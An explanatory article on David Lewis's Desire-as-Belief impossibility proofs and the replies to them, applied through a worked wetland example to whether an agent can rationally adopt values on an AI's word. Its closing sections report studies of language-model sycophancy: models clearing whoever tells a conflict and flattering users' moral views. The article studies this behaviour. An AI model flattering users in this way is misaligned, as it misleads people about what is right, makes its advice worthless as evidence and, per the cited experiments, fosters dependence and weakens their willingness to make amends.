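# Replies to Lewis's desire-as-belief results, and whether they let an agent update its values on an AI's word

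## Belief, desire and the idea that we want what we believe to be good

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, Desire-as-Belief is the thesis that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as strongly as the agent believes it to be good. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, David Lewis (1999) stated the thesis as an equation between two quantities that decision theorists already used. He argued that no rational agent could obey the equation and still learn from evidence in the standard way. Philosophers replied for decades to that argument and to a simpler one that Lewis added in 1996. Some propose a different equation, while others reinterpret the word "good" or reject one of Lewis's assumptions.

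Lewis and his critics were mostly arguing about motivation and ethics, but the same question comes up whenever someone takes advice about what is worth doing, and people now take such advice from AI systems. A forecast of rain changes what a listener believes and, as a result, what the listener plans to do. Suppose an AI states instead that preserving a certain wetland would be good. A listener who trusts the AI will grow more confident that preservation is good. Should the listener also come to want the wetland preserved? Can the ordinary rule for learning from evidence produce that new desire? The answers depend on how beliefs about goodness relate to desires, a relation Lewis tried to make precise.

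### Propositions, credence and conditioning

Decision theorists in this debate treat propositions as the objects of both belief and desire. They commonly identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the proposition that it rains at a certain time is the set of all worlds where it rains at that time, and it is true if the actual world belongs to the set. "A and B", written A ∧ B, is the set of worlds in both A and B, and "not A", written ¬A, is the set of worlds outside A. The tautology, written ⊤, contains every world, so it is true whichever world is actual.

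Belief comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will stay alive until his next conference presentation, and is less confident that the presentation will go well. An agent's credence function C assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1 and obeys the rules of probability, so if two propositions cannot both be true, the agent's credence that one or the other is true is the sum of its credences in each.

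Credences change as evidence arrives, and the standard rule for changing them is conditioning. If the agent learns E and nothing more, its new credence in any proposition X is its old credence in X given E:

C_new(X) = C(X given E) = C(X ∧ E) / C(E), provided that C(E) is above 0.

In terms of worlds, the agent discards every world where E is false and scales up its credences in the rest until they total 1, keeping their proportions the same. But some evidence is less decisive, as when someone glances through a fogged window and becomes only 90% confident that it is raining. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalised the rule to cover such cases. The agent takes its credence in X given rain and its credence in X given no rain, then averages them using the new weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

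### Desirability as an average

The desire half of the theory also comes from Jeffrey. In *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, Russell and Hawthorne (2015) introduce it with an example about two boxes. Somebody flipped a coin and put $100 in the first box if it came up heads, and nothing if it came up tails. The second box contains $80. One of the boxes is yours, but you do not know how the coin landed. If it landed heads, the first box is better to own in one sense, but in another sense, which takes your ignorance into account, learning that you have the second is better news. If we measure value in dollars, the first box is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 to you, and the second is worth 80.

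Jeffrey's desirability function V measures value in this second sense. For Russell and Hawthorne, V(A) is how desirable you expect reality to be, conditional on A. To calculate it, take any list of possibilities S₁, S₂ and so on, exactly one of which must be true, and average:

V(A) = V(A ∧ S₁) × C(S₁ given A) + V(A ∧ S₂) × C(S₂ given A) + …

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rain example, we can divide the rainy worlds coarsely, by whether we go to the beach, or finely, by how many millimetres fall in an hour. Either way, the desirability of rain is the average desirability of the different ways it could rain, weighted by how likely each is if it does rain. So no proposition can be better than the best way it might come true, or worse than the worst.

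The statistician Leonard Savage suggested to Jeffrey that V(A) measures the "news value" of A, meaning how much the agent would welcome learning that A is true. That reading suits things beyond the agent's control, such as the weather, as well as acts, which are treated as propositions that the agent can make true. This can seem an odd way to think about one's own choices, since the agent appraises them much as an onlooker would. Lewis preferred a rival theory of choice, causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. But Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that he still thought Jeffrey's V adequate as a measure of desirability. Winning a million dollars, for example, is highly desirable even to someone who can do nothing to bring it about.

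Because the averages use credences as weights, a change in belief can change a desire. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that if you prefer one of two possibilities and learn that it is the likelier, the prospect of getting one or the other becomes more attractive. Likewise, if you learn that the coin was weighted to land heads nine times in ten, the first box is now worth 90 to you, and you would rather have it than the box with $80, although you like money no more than you did before.

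When an agent conditions on E, its new desirability for B is therefore its old desirability for E ∧ B. In Russell and Hawthorne's version of the rule, which is the usual one, learning redistributes credence among worlds but doesn't change the value of any single world, so any change in what the agent wants must come from the change in credence.

### Hume and his opponents

Nothing in this theory refers to goodness. An agent may assign any values it likes to the worlds, as long as it averages them correctly. In this respect the theory fits the view of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts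 and go to market, and the arithmetic only guides a motive that he already has.

Hume's argument for this is that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent anything. When he is angry, he thinks, his anger no more represents something else than his thirst does. A belief can misrepresent the world, but a passion cannot be false, so reason has nothing in it to correct. Hume accepted the consequence that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

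Hume did allow reason an indirect influence on desire. A person who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent will stop longing for it once he is convinced that he is mistaken. Someone who wills an action as a means to an end will likewise lose interest on discovering that it would not work. So even on Hume's view, another person's word can change what we want, as long as it corrects a factual belief on which the desire rests. The effect of simply being told that something is good is less clear. If goodness is a fact about the fruit, the statement can work in the same way as a report about its taste. If calling the fruit good only expresses the speaker's liking for it, the listener has learned something about the speaker and perhaps nothing that bears on the fruit.

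Lewis restated Hume in the terms of decision theory. In *Desire as belief II*, the 1996 sequel, Lewis (1999) took "passion" to cover all desire, including the calm kind, and reason to be the faculty that regulates belief. Hume's doctrine then becomes the claim that our actions serve our values according to our credences. On the resulting division of labour, which Bradley and List (2008) describe in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, a belief captures the weight an agent gives a proposition in its picture of the world, and a desire captures how far the agent prefers the proposition to be true. For a strict Humean, the two are independent even in a perfectly rational agent, so no belief rationally requires a particular desire, or vice versa.

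The opposing view is at least as old as Socrates, who perhaps held that to want something is to think it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates its appeal with a parents' association meeting. If I judge that it would be good to go, that judgement seems enough to motivate me to go, and if I am motivated to go then presumably I want to. Lewis opened his 1988 paper with a harder case, in which a philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Neiss and Meane. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. The anti-Humean concludes that a belief about the good has moved you against your desires.

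Lewis replied that some desires are warm and others are cold. You feel enthusiastic about having Neiss as a colleague and not about hiring the best available candidate, but you may desire both, and nobody claimed that only warm desires can move us. This reply seems enough to defuse the example, since a Humean can always point to some cold desire behind the vote. It does not settle the underlying dispute, because the anti-Humean can accept that the cold desire exists and still ask whether a rational person could believe that hiring Meane would be good and lack the desire.

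### Lewis's equation

To make that question precise, Lewis paired every proposition A with a second proposition, written Å and pronounced "A-halo", to the effect that A is good. A person who satisfies Desire-as-Belief desires things, in Lewis's words, "just to the extent that he believes they would be good". In symbols:

V(A) = C(Å).

An agent that is 70% confident that A is good must then desire A to degree 0.7. The equation is supposed to hold for every proposition A and every rational agent, whatever its credences and values. Hájek and Pettit stress that in Lewis's version, each A has a single halo proposition, Å, which does not vary between agents or change with an agent's state of mind.

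Lewis left open what goodness consists in. Å might state that A is objectively good, but a subjectivist could take it to state that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), use this flexibility to argue that the thesis is not anti-Humean. They read it as a requirement of rationality rather than a description of human psychology, because ordinary weakness of will would refute the description without any mathematics. A Humean can agree that rationality requires certain desires to accompany certain beliefs, as Michael Smith, a prominent defender of the Humean theory, does. Hájek and Pettit keep Lewis's label because they think Humeanism also excludes rational requirements of this kind. The label matters little for an agent taking advice about value. Such an agent needs to know whether its desires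 can continue to match its beliefs about goodness as evidence comes in, and Lewis's proofs cast doubt on whether they can.

The equation is odd even before the proofs begin, because credences run from 0 to 1, whereas desirabilities have no natural zero or unit and may have no upper limit. Lewis's formulation therefore applies only if the agent's values are bounded and we rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. Hájek and Pettit compare the match between V(A) and C(Å) to the fact that water freezes at 0 degrees, which is true on one scale but false on other equally good ones.

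A more serious worry is that the equation does not distinguish how likely a thing is to be good from how good it would be. Russell and Hawthorne imagine a box that almost certainly contains a pair of socks, which would make it just good enough to be worth having, but might contain a deadly python. You can be nearly sure that getting the box is good and still be right not to want it. Lewis set degrees of goodness aside for simplicity, and Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, regards the simplification as harmless. It may well be harmless for Lewis's test of the equation, but an agent acting on advice will usually need to know how good or bad the outcomes could be. The example that follows therefore has two versions.

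### An AI's word about a wetland

Let A be the proposition that a certain wetland is preserved, and Å the proposition that preserving it is good. The agent starts out undecided on both counts, with C(A) = C(Å) = 0.5. It then consults an AI. Let T be the event of the AI's stating that A is good. The agent considers the AI a fairly reliable judge: the probability of T is 0.8 if preservation is good and 0.2 if it is not. The agent's credence that the AI will make the statement is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and conditioning on it gives

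C(Å given T) = (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.8.

If the AI had not made the statement, the agent's credence in Å would have dropped to 0.2. Suppose A is also independent of Å and T, both separately and jointly. Then whether the wetland survives is no evidence about whether its survival would be good or about what the AI will state, and hearing the AI's statement leaves C(A) at 0.5.

In the simple version, goodness has no degrees and V runs from 0 to 1. Desire-as-Belief puts V(A) at 0.5 before the AI speaks and requires it to be 0.8 afterwards. In Jeffrey's theory, the new V(A) is the old value of V(A ∧ T), an average over the worlds where the wetland survives and the AI has made its statement. That average depends on values the agent held before hearing anything. Nothing so far guarantees that the two calculations agree, either here or after anything else the agent might learn.

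In the second version, value comes in degrees. Preserving the wetland is worth 10 if Å is true and −4 if it is not, perhaps because the land would otherwise have gone to a better use. Not preserving it is worth 5 in either case. The AI's statement has no value of its own, so worlds that differ only in whether T occurs are equally good.

| Worlds | Credence before the AI speaks | Value |
|---|---|---|
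| Wetland preserved, and preserving it is good (A ∧ Å) | 0.25 | 10 |
| Wetland preserved, and preserving it is not good (A ∧ ¬Å) | 0.25 | −4 |
| Wetland not preserved, though preserving it is good (¬A ∧ Å) | 0.25 | 5 |
| Wetland not preserved, and preserving it is not good (¬A ∧ ¬Å) | 0.25 | 5 |

Before the AI speaks, V(A) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, while V(¬A) = 5, so the agent prefers that the wetland not be preserved. Then the AI says that preserving it is good. Can hearing T change what the agent wants through ordinary conditioning?

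## Lewis's impossibility results and what they assume

In the simple version of the wetland example, the agent starts out as Desire-as-Belief requires, with V(A) and C(Å) both at 0.5. Lewis proved that something the agent might learn would make the two values differ, unless the agent has almost no uncertainty or almost no preferences. This evidence need not be a statement by an AI or anyone else.

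The proofs depend on exactly what the thesis claims. Written out in full, it is that

there is a halo function, assigning to every proposition A a proposition Å, such that for every A, and for every rational agent with credences C and desirabilities V, V(A) = C(Å).

This statement fixes the halo function, and so what Å is, before considering different agents or the same agent at different times. If we could choose a new halo function for each agent, the thesis would be almost trivial. For an agent that desires A to degree 0.7, we could pick any proposition in which that agent has credence 0.7 and label it Å. Lewis thought this too easy a victory for an anti-Humean to celebrate, because nothing would make such a proposition the proposition that A is good.

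Lewis denied that the equation can hold for all rational credence functions, so one agent whose desires happen to match its beliefs is no counterexample. Schwarz, in *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, describes an agent who wants only that whatever ought to be the case is the case, and notes that the equation can hold for that agent's present credences. Oddly, such an agent must also give some credence to moral dilemmas, in which a proposition and its negation both ought to be true. An agent moves from one credence function to another whenever it learns something, so the practical worry is how long a match can last. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, suggests that harmony between desire and value judgement would be overly fragile if the slightest new information could end it.

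### The proof of 1988

Lewis first compared how the two sides of the equation respond to uncertain evidence. Let E be the proposition that a survey of the wetland found a rare bird, and suppose that the agent has credence 0.5 in E. Learning E would raise its credence that the wetland is preserved from 0.5 to 0.75, since the council tends to protect rare birds, and would also raise its credence that preservation is good from 0.5 to 0.75. Learning that the survey found no such bird would lower each to 0.25. Now the agent glimpses a blurred copy of the survey, and its credence in E shifts to some number x. By Jeffrey's generalised rule,

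C_new(Å) = 0.75x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.25 + 0.5x.

On a graph this is a straight line. The desirability of A behaves differently, because it is an average over the worlds where A is true, and the agent's credence in A is changing too. That credence appears in the denominator:

V_new(A) = [0.75x × V(A ∧ E) + 0.25(1 − x) × V(A ∧ ¬E)] / (0.25 + 0.5x).

Suppose that the thesis will hold once the agent knows the survey's outcome, whichever it is. Then V(A ∧ E) must be 0.75 and V(A ∧ ¬E) must be 0.25. But at x = 0.5, before the agent sees the outcome, the formula gives V(A) = 0.3125 / 0.5 = 0.625, whereas C(Å) is 0.5. Other values for V(A ∧ E) and V(A ∧ ¬E) would not make the thesis hold for every x. If we set the expressions for V(A) and C(Å) equal and multiply out, we get a quadratic equation in x, which has at most two solutions, so the agent's desire can match its belief at no more than two values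 of x.

Hájek and Pettit describe the general proof in the same terms, with C(Å) following a linear function and V(A) following a quotient of linear functions. The two can agree throughout only if E makes no difference to the agent's credence in A, or makes no difference to its credence in Å. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller (2000) infers that no evidence could change both how likely the agent thinks A is and how much it desires A.

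Yet evidence does this all the time. In Lewis's own example, Frederic knows that Stanley keeps pacifying a band of pirates by telling them he is an orphan, and then discovers that this is a lie. Frederic now thinks it more likely that the pirates will be angry with Stanley, because they will probably find out too. He also thinks that Stanley deserves their anger and, being moralistic, he now has a stronger desire for them to be angry. Nothing about this seems irrational.

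### Invariance and Independence

Lewis came to think this proof was needlessly complicated. *Desire-as-belief implies opinionation or indifference* (Arló Costa, Collins and Levi, 1995) gave a simpler one, and Lewis's second paper then gave one that was simpler still, which begins with an agent that learns A itself.

The agent's new desirability for A is its old desirability for A ∧ A, which is simply A:

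V_new(A) = V(A ∧ A) = V(A).

Invariance is the assumption that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. It holds in the theory as Lewis used it because V(A), the desirability of A, is an average over the worlds where A is true, weighted by credence given A. Learning A rules out only worlds where A is false, so it doesn't change that average.

The agent's credence in Å, meanwhile, moves from C(Å) to C(Å given A). Desire-as-Belief is supposed to hold after the agent learns A as well as before, so

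C(Å given A) = V_new(A) = V(A) = C(Å).

Lewis separated this chain into two equations:

V(A) = C(Å given A)

C(Å given A) = C(Å).

Desire-as-Belief is equivalent to the two equations together. The upper one equates desire with a conditional belief. The lower one, Independence, requires that the truth of A be no evidence either way about whether A is good.

An anti-Humean might object that Invariance is wrong because new beliefs about the good should be able to change how good a world seems. Lewis answered that a world is specific in every relevant respect, so it already includes a hypothesis about what is good. He considered a case in which pain is the sole good and everyone is about to suffer excruciating, everlasting pain. He said that this would be good and that he valued it highly, but he gave it negligible credence because he believed that pain is no good. On this view, beliefs about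 value affect how likely a world seems but never how good it seems. Later critics reject Invariance, partly because a desire seems to lapse once the agent is sure it has what it wanted.

Independence looks doubtful even before Lewis argues against it. Piller gives the example of John, who joins parties only when he is in a good mood, and whose good moods make parties succeed. His arrival is then evidence that his arrival is good, but under Desire-as-Belief no rational agent could treat it as such. The rest of Lewis's proof shows that a defender of the thesis can't avoid the problem by considering only agents for whom A and Å are unconnected, like the agent in the wetland example.

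### How learning destroys Independence

Suppose a trusted colleague knows whether the council has decided to preserve the wetland and whether preserving it would be good. The colleague lets slip only that at least one answer is yes, so the agent learns "A or Å". It rules out the worlds where the wetland is not preserved and preserving it is not good, and raises the probability of each of the other three possibilities from 1/4 to 1/3. The table shows the result, along with the results of learning two other things instead.

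| | Before | After "A or Å" | After "not both A and Å" | After "A or not Å" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ∧ Å | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A ∧ ¬Å | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| ¬A ∧ Å | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| ¬A ∧ ¬Å | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C(Å) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C(Å given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

After the agent learns "A or Å", its credence that preservation is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Its credence that preservation is good given that it happens stays at 1/2, because the agent has ruled out no world in which the wetland is preserved. Independence held before but now fails, and so does Desire-as-Belief, which entails it. The desirabilities show this directly, since V(A) is still 1/2 while C(Å) is 2/3. V(A) does not change because it is an average over worlds that the colleague's remark did not affect. Learning "not both A and Å", Bradley and List's example, also breaks Independence.

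Allowing degrees of goodness does not avoid the problem. Lewis had already extended his argument in 1988 to a version of the thesis on which V(A) equals the expected goodness of A, where the agent multiplies each degree of goodness that A might have by its credence that A has that degree, and adds up the results. In the second version of the wetland example, where preservation is worth either 10 or −4, this expectation starts at 3, equal to V(A). After "A or Å" the expectation becomes

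(2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × (−4) = 16/3, or about 5.3,

but V(A) is still 3. Losing the wetland is worth 5 either way. Judged by its beliefs about goodness, the agent should now favour preservation, yet by its desirabilities it should still prefer that the wetland not be preserved.

Jeffrey's calculation makes sense here. If we suppose that the wetland is preserved, "A or Å" is true whether or not preservation is good, so the colleague's remark gives no reason to think that preservation is good. Several replies to Lewis build on this idea by making desire depend on beliefs about goodness given A instead of unconditional beliefs about goodness.

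Hájek and Pettit reply that weakening strict equality to near-equality or proportionality would not help the anti-Humean, and Lewis's derivation of Independence confirms this. Suppose that V(A) need only be k times C(Å), for some fixed positive k. When the agent learns A, Invariance gives k × C(Å given A) = k × C(Å). Dividing both sides by k gives the same Independence condition as before.

Suppose instead that V(A) need only lie within 0.05 of C(Å). Then C(Å) and C(Å given A) must each lie within 0.05 of V(A), and so within 0.1 of each other. The gap between 2/3 and 1/2 is already too wide, and other cases produce much wider ones. Suppose an agent is 10% confident that preservation is good and 1% confident that it will happen, and regards the two as independent. Its credence in "A or Å" is 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.109. If it learns that proposition, its credence in Å rises to 0.1 / 0.109,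 or about 0.92, while its credence in Å given A stays at 0.1. If it learns "A or not Å" instead, C(Å) falls below C(Å given A), so no fixed correction would restore the match.

### Opinionation or indifference

As Williams notes, the proof requires the agent to have nonzero credence in each of the four combinations of A and Å. Independence guarantees this whenever C(A) and C(Å) are both strictly between 0 and 1, because the credence in each combination is then a product of two positive numbers. An agent could therefore keep satisfying Desire-as-Belief, whatever it might learn, only if it were certain whether A is good for every A whose truth it is uncertain about.

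Such certainty leaves little room for preferences. Suppose the agent thinks the wetland might be preserved, farmed or built over. It is certain that preservation is good and that farming is not, so it desires preservation to degree 1 and farming to degree 0. The desirability of the proposition that the wetland is either preserved or farmed is an average of 1 and 0, so it lies between them, and by Desire-as-Belief the agent must be unsure whether this proposition is good. The agent is also unsure whether the proposition is true, since the land might be built over, so Lewis's proof applies to it. The agent can avoid this only by valuing all three outcomes equally. An agent that satisfies the thesis therefore either has made up its mind about the facts or does not care how they turn out, which is the result Arló Costa and colleagues named their paper after.

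The difficulty also arises when belief is not measured in degrees. In *Belief, Desire, and Revision*, Collins (1988) examined a qualitative version of the thesis, which is about what an agent believes outright. According to Bradley and Stefánsson's *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, he showed that this version conflicts with plausible constraints on how a rational agent revises such beliefs. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek proved a stronger version of Lewis's 1996 result in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), and Russell and Hawthorne have since proved more general theorems of the same kind.

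### What follows, and from which premises

Graham Oddie thought that Lewis's argument, if sound, would come about as close to refuting realism about value as any argument could, though he did not think it was sound. Hájek and Pettit accept the proofs but reject Oddie's assessment of what they would imply. Their view is more convincing, because Lewis nowhere relied on what "good" means. The same algebra would apply if Å stated that A is good for the agent, or that A would satisfy the agent's considered desires. Lewis's argument therefore counts equally against egoists and subjectivists, so it can hardly prove that there are no facts about value.

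Lewis's results do not prove that beliefs about value are impossible either. In both proofs Å is an ordinary proposition, and the agent's credence in it changes with the evidence, including testimony. Hearing the AI's statement T raises C(Å) from 0.5 to 0.8, whether or not Desire-as-Belief is true. Independence still holds after the agent hears T in the wetland example. Whether the wetland is preserved has no bearing on what the AI will state or on whether preservation is good, so C(Å given A) also rises to 0.8. Lewis's results do remove the guarantee that an agent's desires will continue to match its beliefs about goodness whatever it learns.

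Piller thinks even this is too much to give up. A reflective agent deliberates, concludes that some option is best, and then wants to take it. If no belief could rationally commit an agent to a desire, nobody could reflectively follow any theory of practical reason, including Lewis's own. Piller infers that Lewis's argument must contain a mistake. Many of Lewis's other critics also want to preserve some rational link between judging a thing good and wanting it, but they disagree about which of his premises to reject. There are five main candidates.

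1. Fixed content. Å remains the same proposition while the agent's credences change. Hájek and Pettit deny this for some meanings of "good" and "right". If what Å states depends on the agent's own state of mind, then Å can change along with the credences and preserve the match.

2. Equality with unconditional credence. The thesis sets V(A) equal to C(Å), whether or not A is true. Huw Price puts C(Å given A) in its place, which keeps the upper of Lewis's two equations and drops Independence. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that Humeans and anti-Humeans alike should equate desire with expected goodness, and that neither side needs Desire-as-Belief.

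3. Invariance. Learning A does not change V(A). Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues against this assumption, as he and Bradley do in their joint paper. Bradley and List think it loses its plausibility whenever A and Å are correlated.

4. Evidential decision theory. V(A) weights worlds by the agent's credence given A. Lewis defended this choice with the case of an act that would serve your ends but would also be evidence that some dreadful misfortune awaits you. You should perform the act, he held, but you do not desire to, because you want good news, and his subject was desire. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, doubts that our everyday notion of desire is so clearly about news. He and, separately, Byrne and Hájek propose measuring desire by causal decision theory, on which the step from the thesis to Independence no longer goes through.

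5. Closure under conditioning. If an agent's credences are rational, then so are the credences it would reach by conditioning on any proposition it considers possible. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, Lewis inferred this kind of closure from the claim that learning proceeds by conditioning. Williams replies that some propositions might never be the whole of what anyone learns, even if all learning does proceed by conditioning. Bradley and List show that if facts and values are probabilistically independent, a restricted form of the thesis survives learning purely factual propositions, which "A or Å" is not. Oddie goes further and denies that beliefs about degrees of goodness change by conditioning at all.

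## What it takes to update one's values on an AI's word

Whatever is wrong with Desire-as-Belief, ordinary conditioning can reverse the agent's preference in the second version of the wetland example, where V(A) started at 3 and V(¬A) at 5. Once the AI's statement has raised the agent's credence in Å to 0.8,

V_new(A) = V(A ∧ T) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−4) = 7.2.

V(¬A) is still 5, so the agent now prefers preservation. This is value deference by conditioning. The agent sets its desirability for A according to what another agent reports about A's value, and needs only the standard rule for learning from evidence to do so.

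In this calculation, the agent can take the AI's word about what to want only because it already cared whether preservation was good. A developer with the same credences might instead assign 3 to every world where the wetland is preserved and 5 to every world where it is not, whether or not preservation is good. Before the AI speaks, the two agree about V(A) and V(¬A). Afterwards, the developer is just as confident as the first agent that preservation is good, but the developer's V(A) is still 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.

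The developer breaks no rule of Jeffrey's theory, so the theory permits value deference but doesn't require it. A reply to Lewis that is meant to let agents defer about value must pass three tests.

1. Evidence. The AI's statement must bear on whether A is good, so C(Å given T) must differ from C(Å).

2. Transfer. The change in belief must carry desire with it. V(A ∧ T) must differ from V(A), and the difference must come from the new credence in Å, not from the agent's liking or disliking the statement itself.

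3. Durability. The link between belief and desire must still hold after the agent conditions on anything else it might learn.

Durability matters partly because advice can turn out to be worthless. Suppose the agent later discovers that the AI would have praised the wetland whatever the truth. Its credence in Å should return to 0.5 and its V(A) to 3, and conditioning on the discovery makes both changes. An agent that had overwritten its old value with 7.2 on hearing T could not recover it this way.

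Desire-as-Belief fails the test of durability, because learning "A or Å" raises C(Å) but leaves V(A) unchanged, whether the agent learns it before or after T. So anyone who claims that desire follows belief about the good has to specify which belief it follows.

### Likelihood ratios and flattery

The strength of T as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the AI would make the statement if preservation were good, divided by the probability that it would do so if preservation were not good. In the example this is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. By Bayes's theorem, the agent multiplies its old odds by the ratio:

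C(Å given T) / C(¬Å given T) = [C(T given Å) / C(T given ¬Å)] × [C(Å) / C(¬Å)].

Even odds become 4 to 1, which is a credence of 0.8. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, so the evidence test amounts to requiring a ratio other than 1, provided the agent is not already certain about Å.

Passing the tests does not guarantee a change of mind. A sceptical agent that starts with C(Å) = 0.1 ends up at 4/13, or about 0.31. Its V(A) rises from −2.6 to 0.3, still far below 5. Since V(A) is 14 times the credence in Å, minus 4, preservation is the better prospect only when that credence exceeds 9/14. An agent that starts undecided needs a likelihood ratio above 1.8 to reach that point.

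Now suppose the AI tells each user whatever that user already approves of, and the agent has described the wetland fondly. The AI will say that preservation is good whether or not it is, so the ratio is 1/1, C(Å) stays at 0.5 and V(A) stays at 3. A colleague who read the reply without seeing the question could infer that the agent is fond of the wetland, but could learn nothing about the wetland beyond what that fondness indicates.

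Real systems are more likely to flatter some of the time. The following arithmetic does not come from a published study, but it is short. Let f be the probability that the AI simply agrees with the user, and suppose that otherwise it judges as reliably as before. For a user who seems to approve, the ratio is

[f + 0.8(1 − f)] / [f + 0.2(1 − f)].

| Probability of flattery (f) | Likelihood ratio of T | C(Å given T) | V(A) after T |
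|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 0.68 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 3 |

Once the AI's probability of flattering, f, exceeds about 35%, its praise no longer gives the agent enough reason to switch. But its refusal to praise the wetland is equally strong evidence for any f below 1. Flattery of this user is always favourable, so the AI withholds praise only when it is really judging. It does so with probability 0.2(1 − f) if preservation is good and 0.8(1 − f) if it is not, and since (1 − f) cancels, the likelihood ratio is always 1/4. Someone consulting a partial flatterer should therefore discount its approval but not its criticism.

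### How language models judge and how people respond

Much of the data on flattery in moral advice comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the writer was at fault. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed and 2,000 whose writers it had cleared. When asked for a one-word verdict, OpenAI's GPT-4o cleared 95% of the writers the forum had cleared, but also 52% of those the forum had blamed.

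Likelihood ratios can be calculated from the error rates that Cheng and colleagues report, though they do not calculate them. For "not at fault", GPT-4o's ratio was 0.95 / 0.52, or about 1.8. For "at fault", it was 0.48 / 0.05, or 9.6. Its criticism was therefore much stronger evidence than its approval, as one would expect of a partial flatterer. An AI whose approval had a ratio of about 1.8 would only just change the undecided agent's mind about the wetland, raising V(A) to about 5.05. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared only 18% of the writers whom the forum had blamed but condemned 47% of those whom the forum had cleared, so its approval was stronger evidence than its criticism.

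These ratios measure agreement with a forum, which can be wrong. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used a design that depends less on the forum's judgement. They took 1,000 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the writer, and paired each post with a version told by the other party. In spring 2026, they asked four models for a one-word verdict on each version, using both the public apps and the programming interfaces (APIs) for developers. A model that clears both tellers is siding with whoever tells the story, unless it finds that nobody was at fault.

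If the forum was right to blame the other party, the results also limit how strongly "not at fault" can count as evidence. A model that clears both tellers has cleared the guilty one, so its probability of clearing a guilty teller is at least the share of conflicts in which it cleared both. Its probability of clearing an innocent teller is at most 1. The ratio of the second probability to the first is therefore at most 1 divided by that share.

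| Model | Cleared both tellers, app | Cleared both tellers, API | Highest possible ratio for "not at fault", app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% | 2.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% | 2.2 |

Of the four apps, only Gemini's could be as informative as the AI in the wetland example, whose ratio is 4. A model can also deserve more or less trust depending on how one accesses it. Through the API, DeepSeek's ratio was at most about 1.2.

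Some evidence suggests that flattery has limits. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), eight models faced moral dilemmas and accommodated views close to their own, but stopped doing so beyond a distance that varied between models. The ratio may therefore be close to 1 for a user whose opinion falls within that distance, and well above 1 for a user whose opinion falls outside it. Flattery is also hard to trace to one stage of training. Many researchers blame preference training, in which developers train a model on people's preferences between replies. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage and found that before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the flattery score that they had after it.

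People do not seem to discount the advice accordingly. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, report an experiment from May 2023 that asked 1,269 participants whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT. It had argued for either side when asked the same question in different words, so its advice was very weak evidence about the right answer. Yet 77% of those advised to push the stranger thought this was right, compared with 23% of those advised not to. Adding an argument to the advice made no significant difference, as the figures were then 70% and 27%.

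Flattering advice also affects how people see their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right, were about 10% less willing to make amends, and trusted the model more. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect, and people who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected. If greater trust means assuming a higher likelihood ratio, people are raising the ratio for flattering advice when they should be lowering it.

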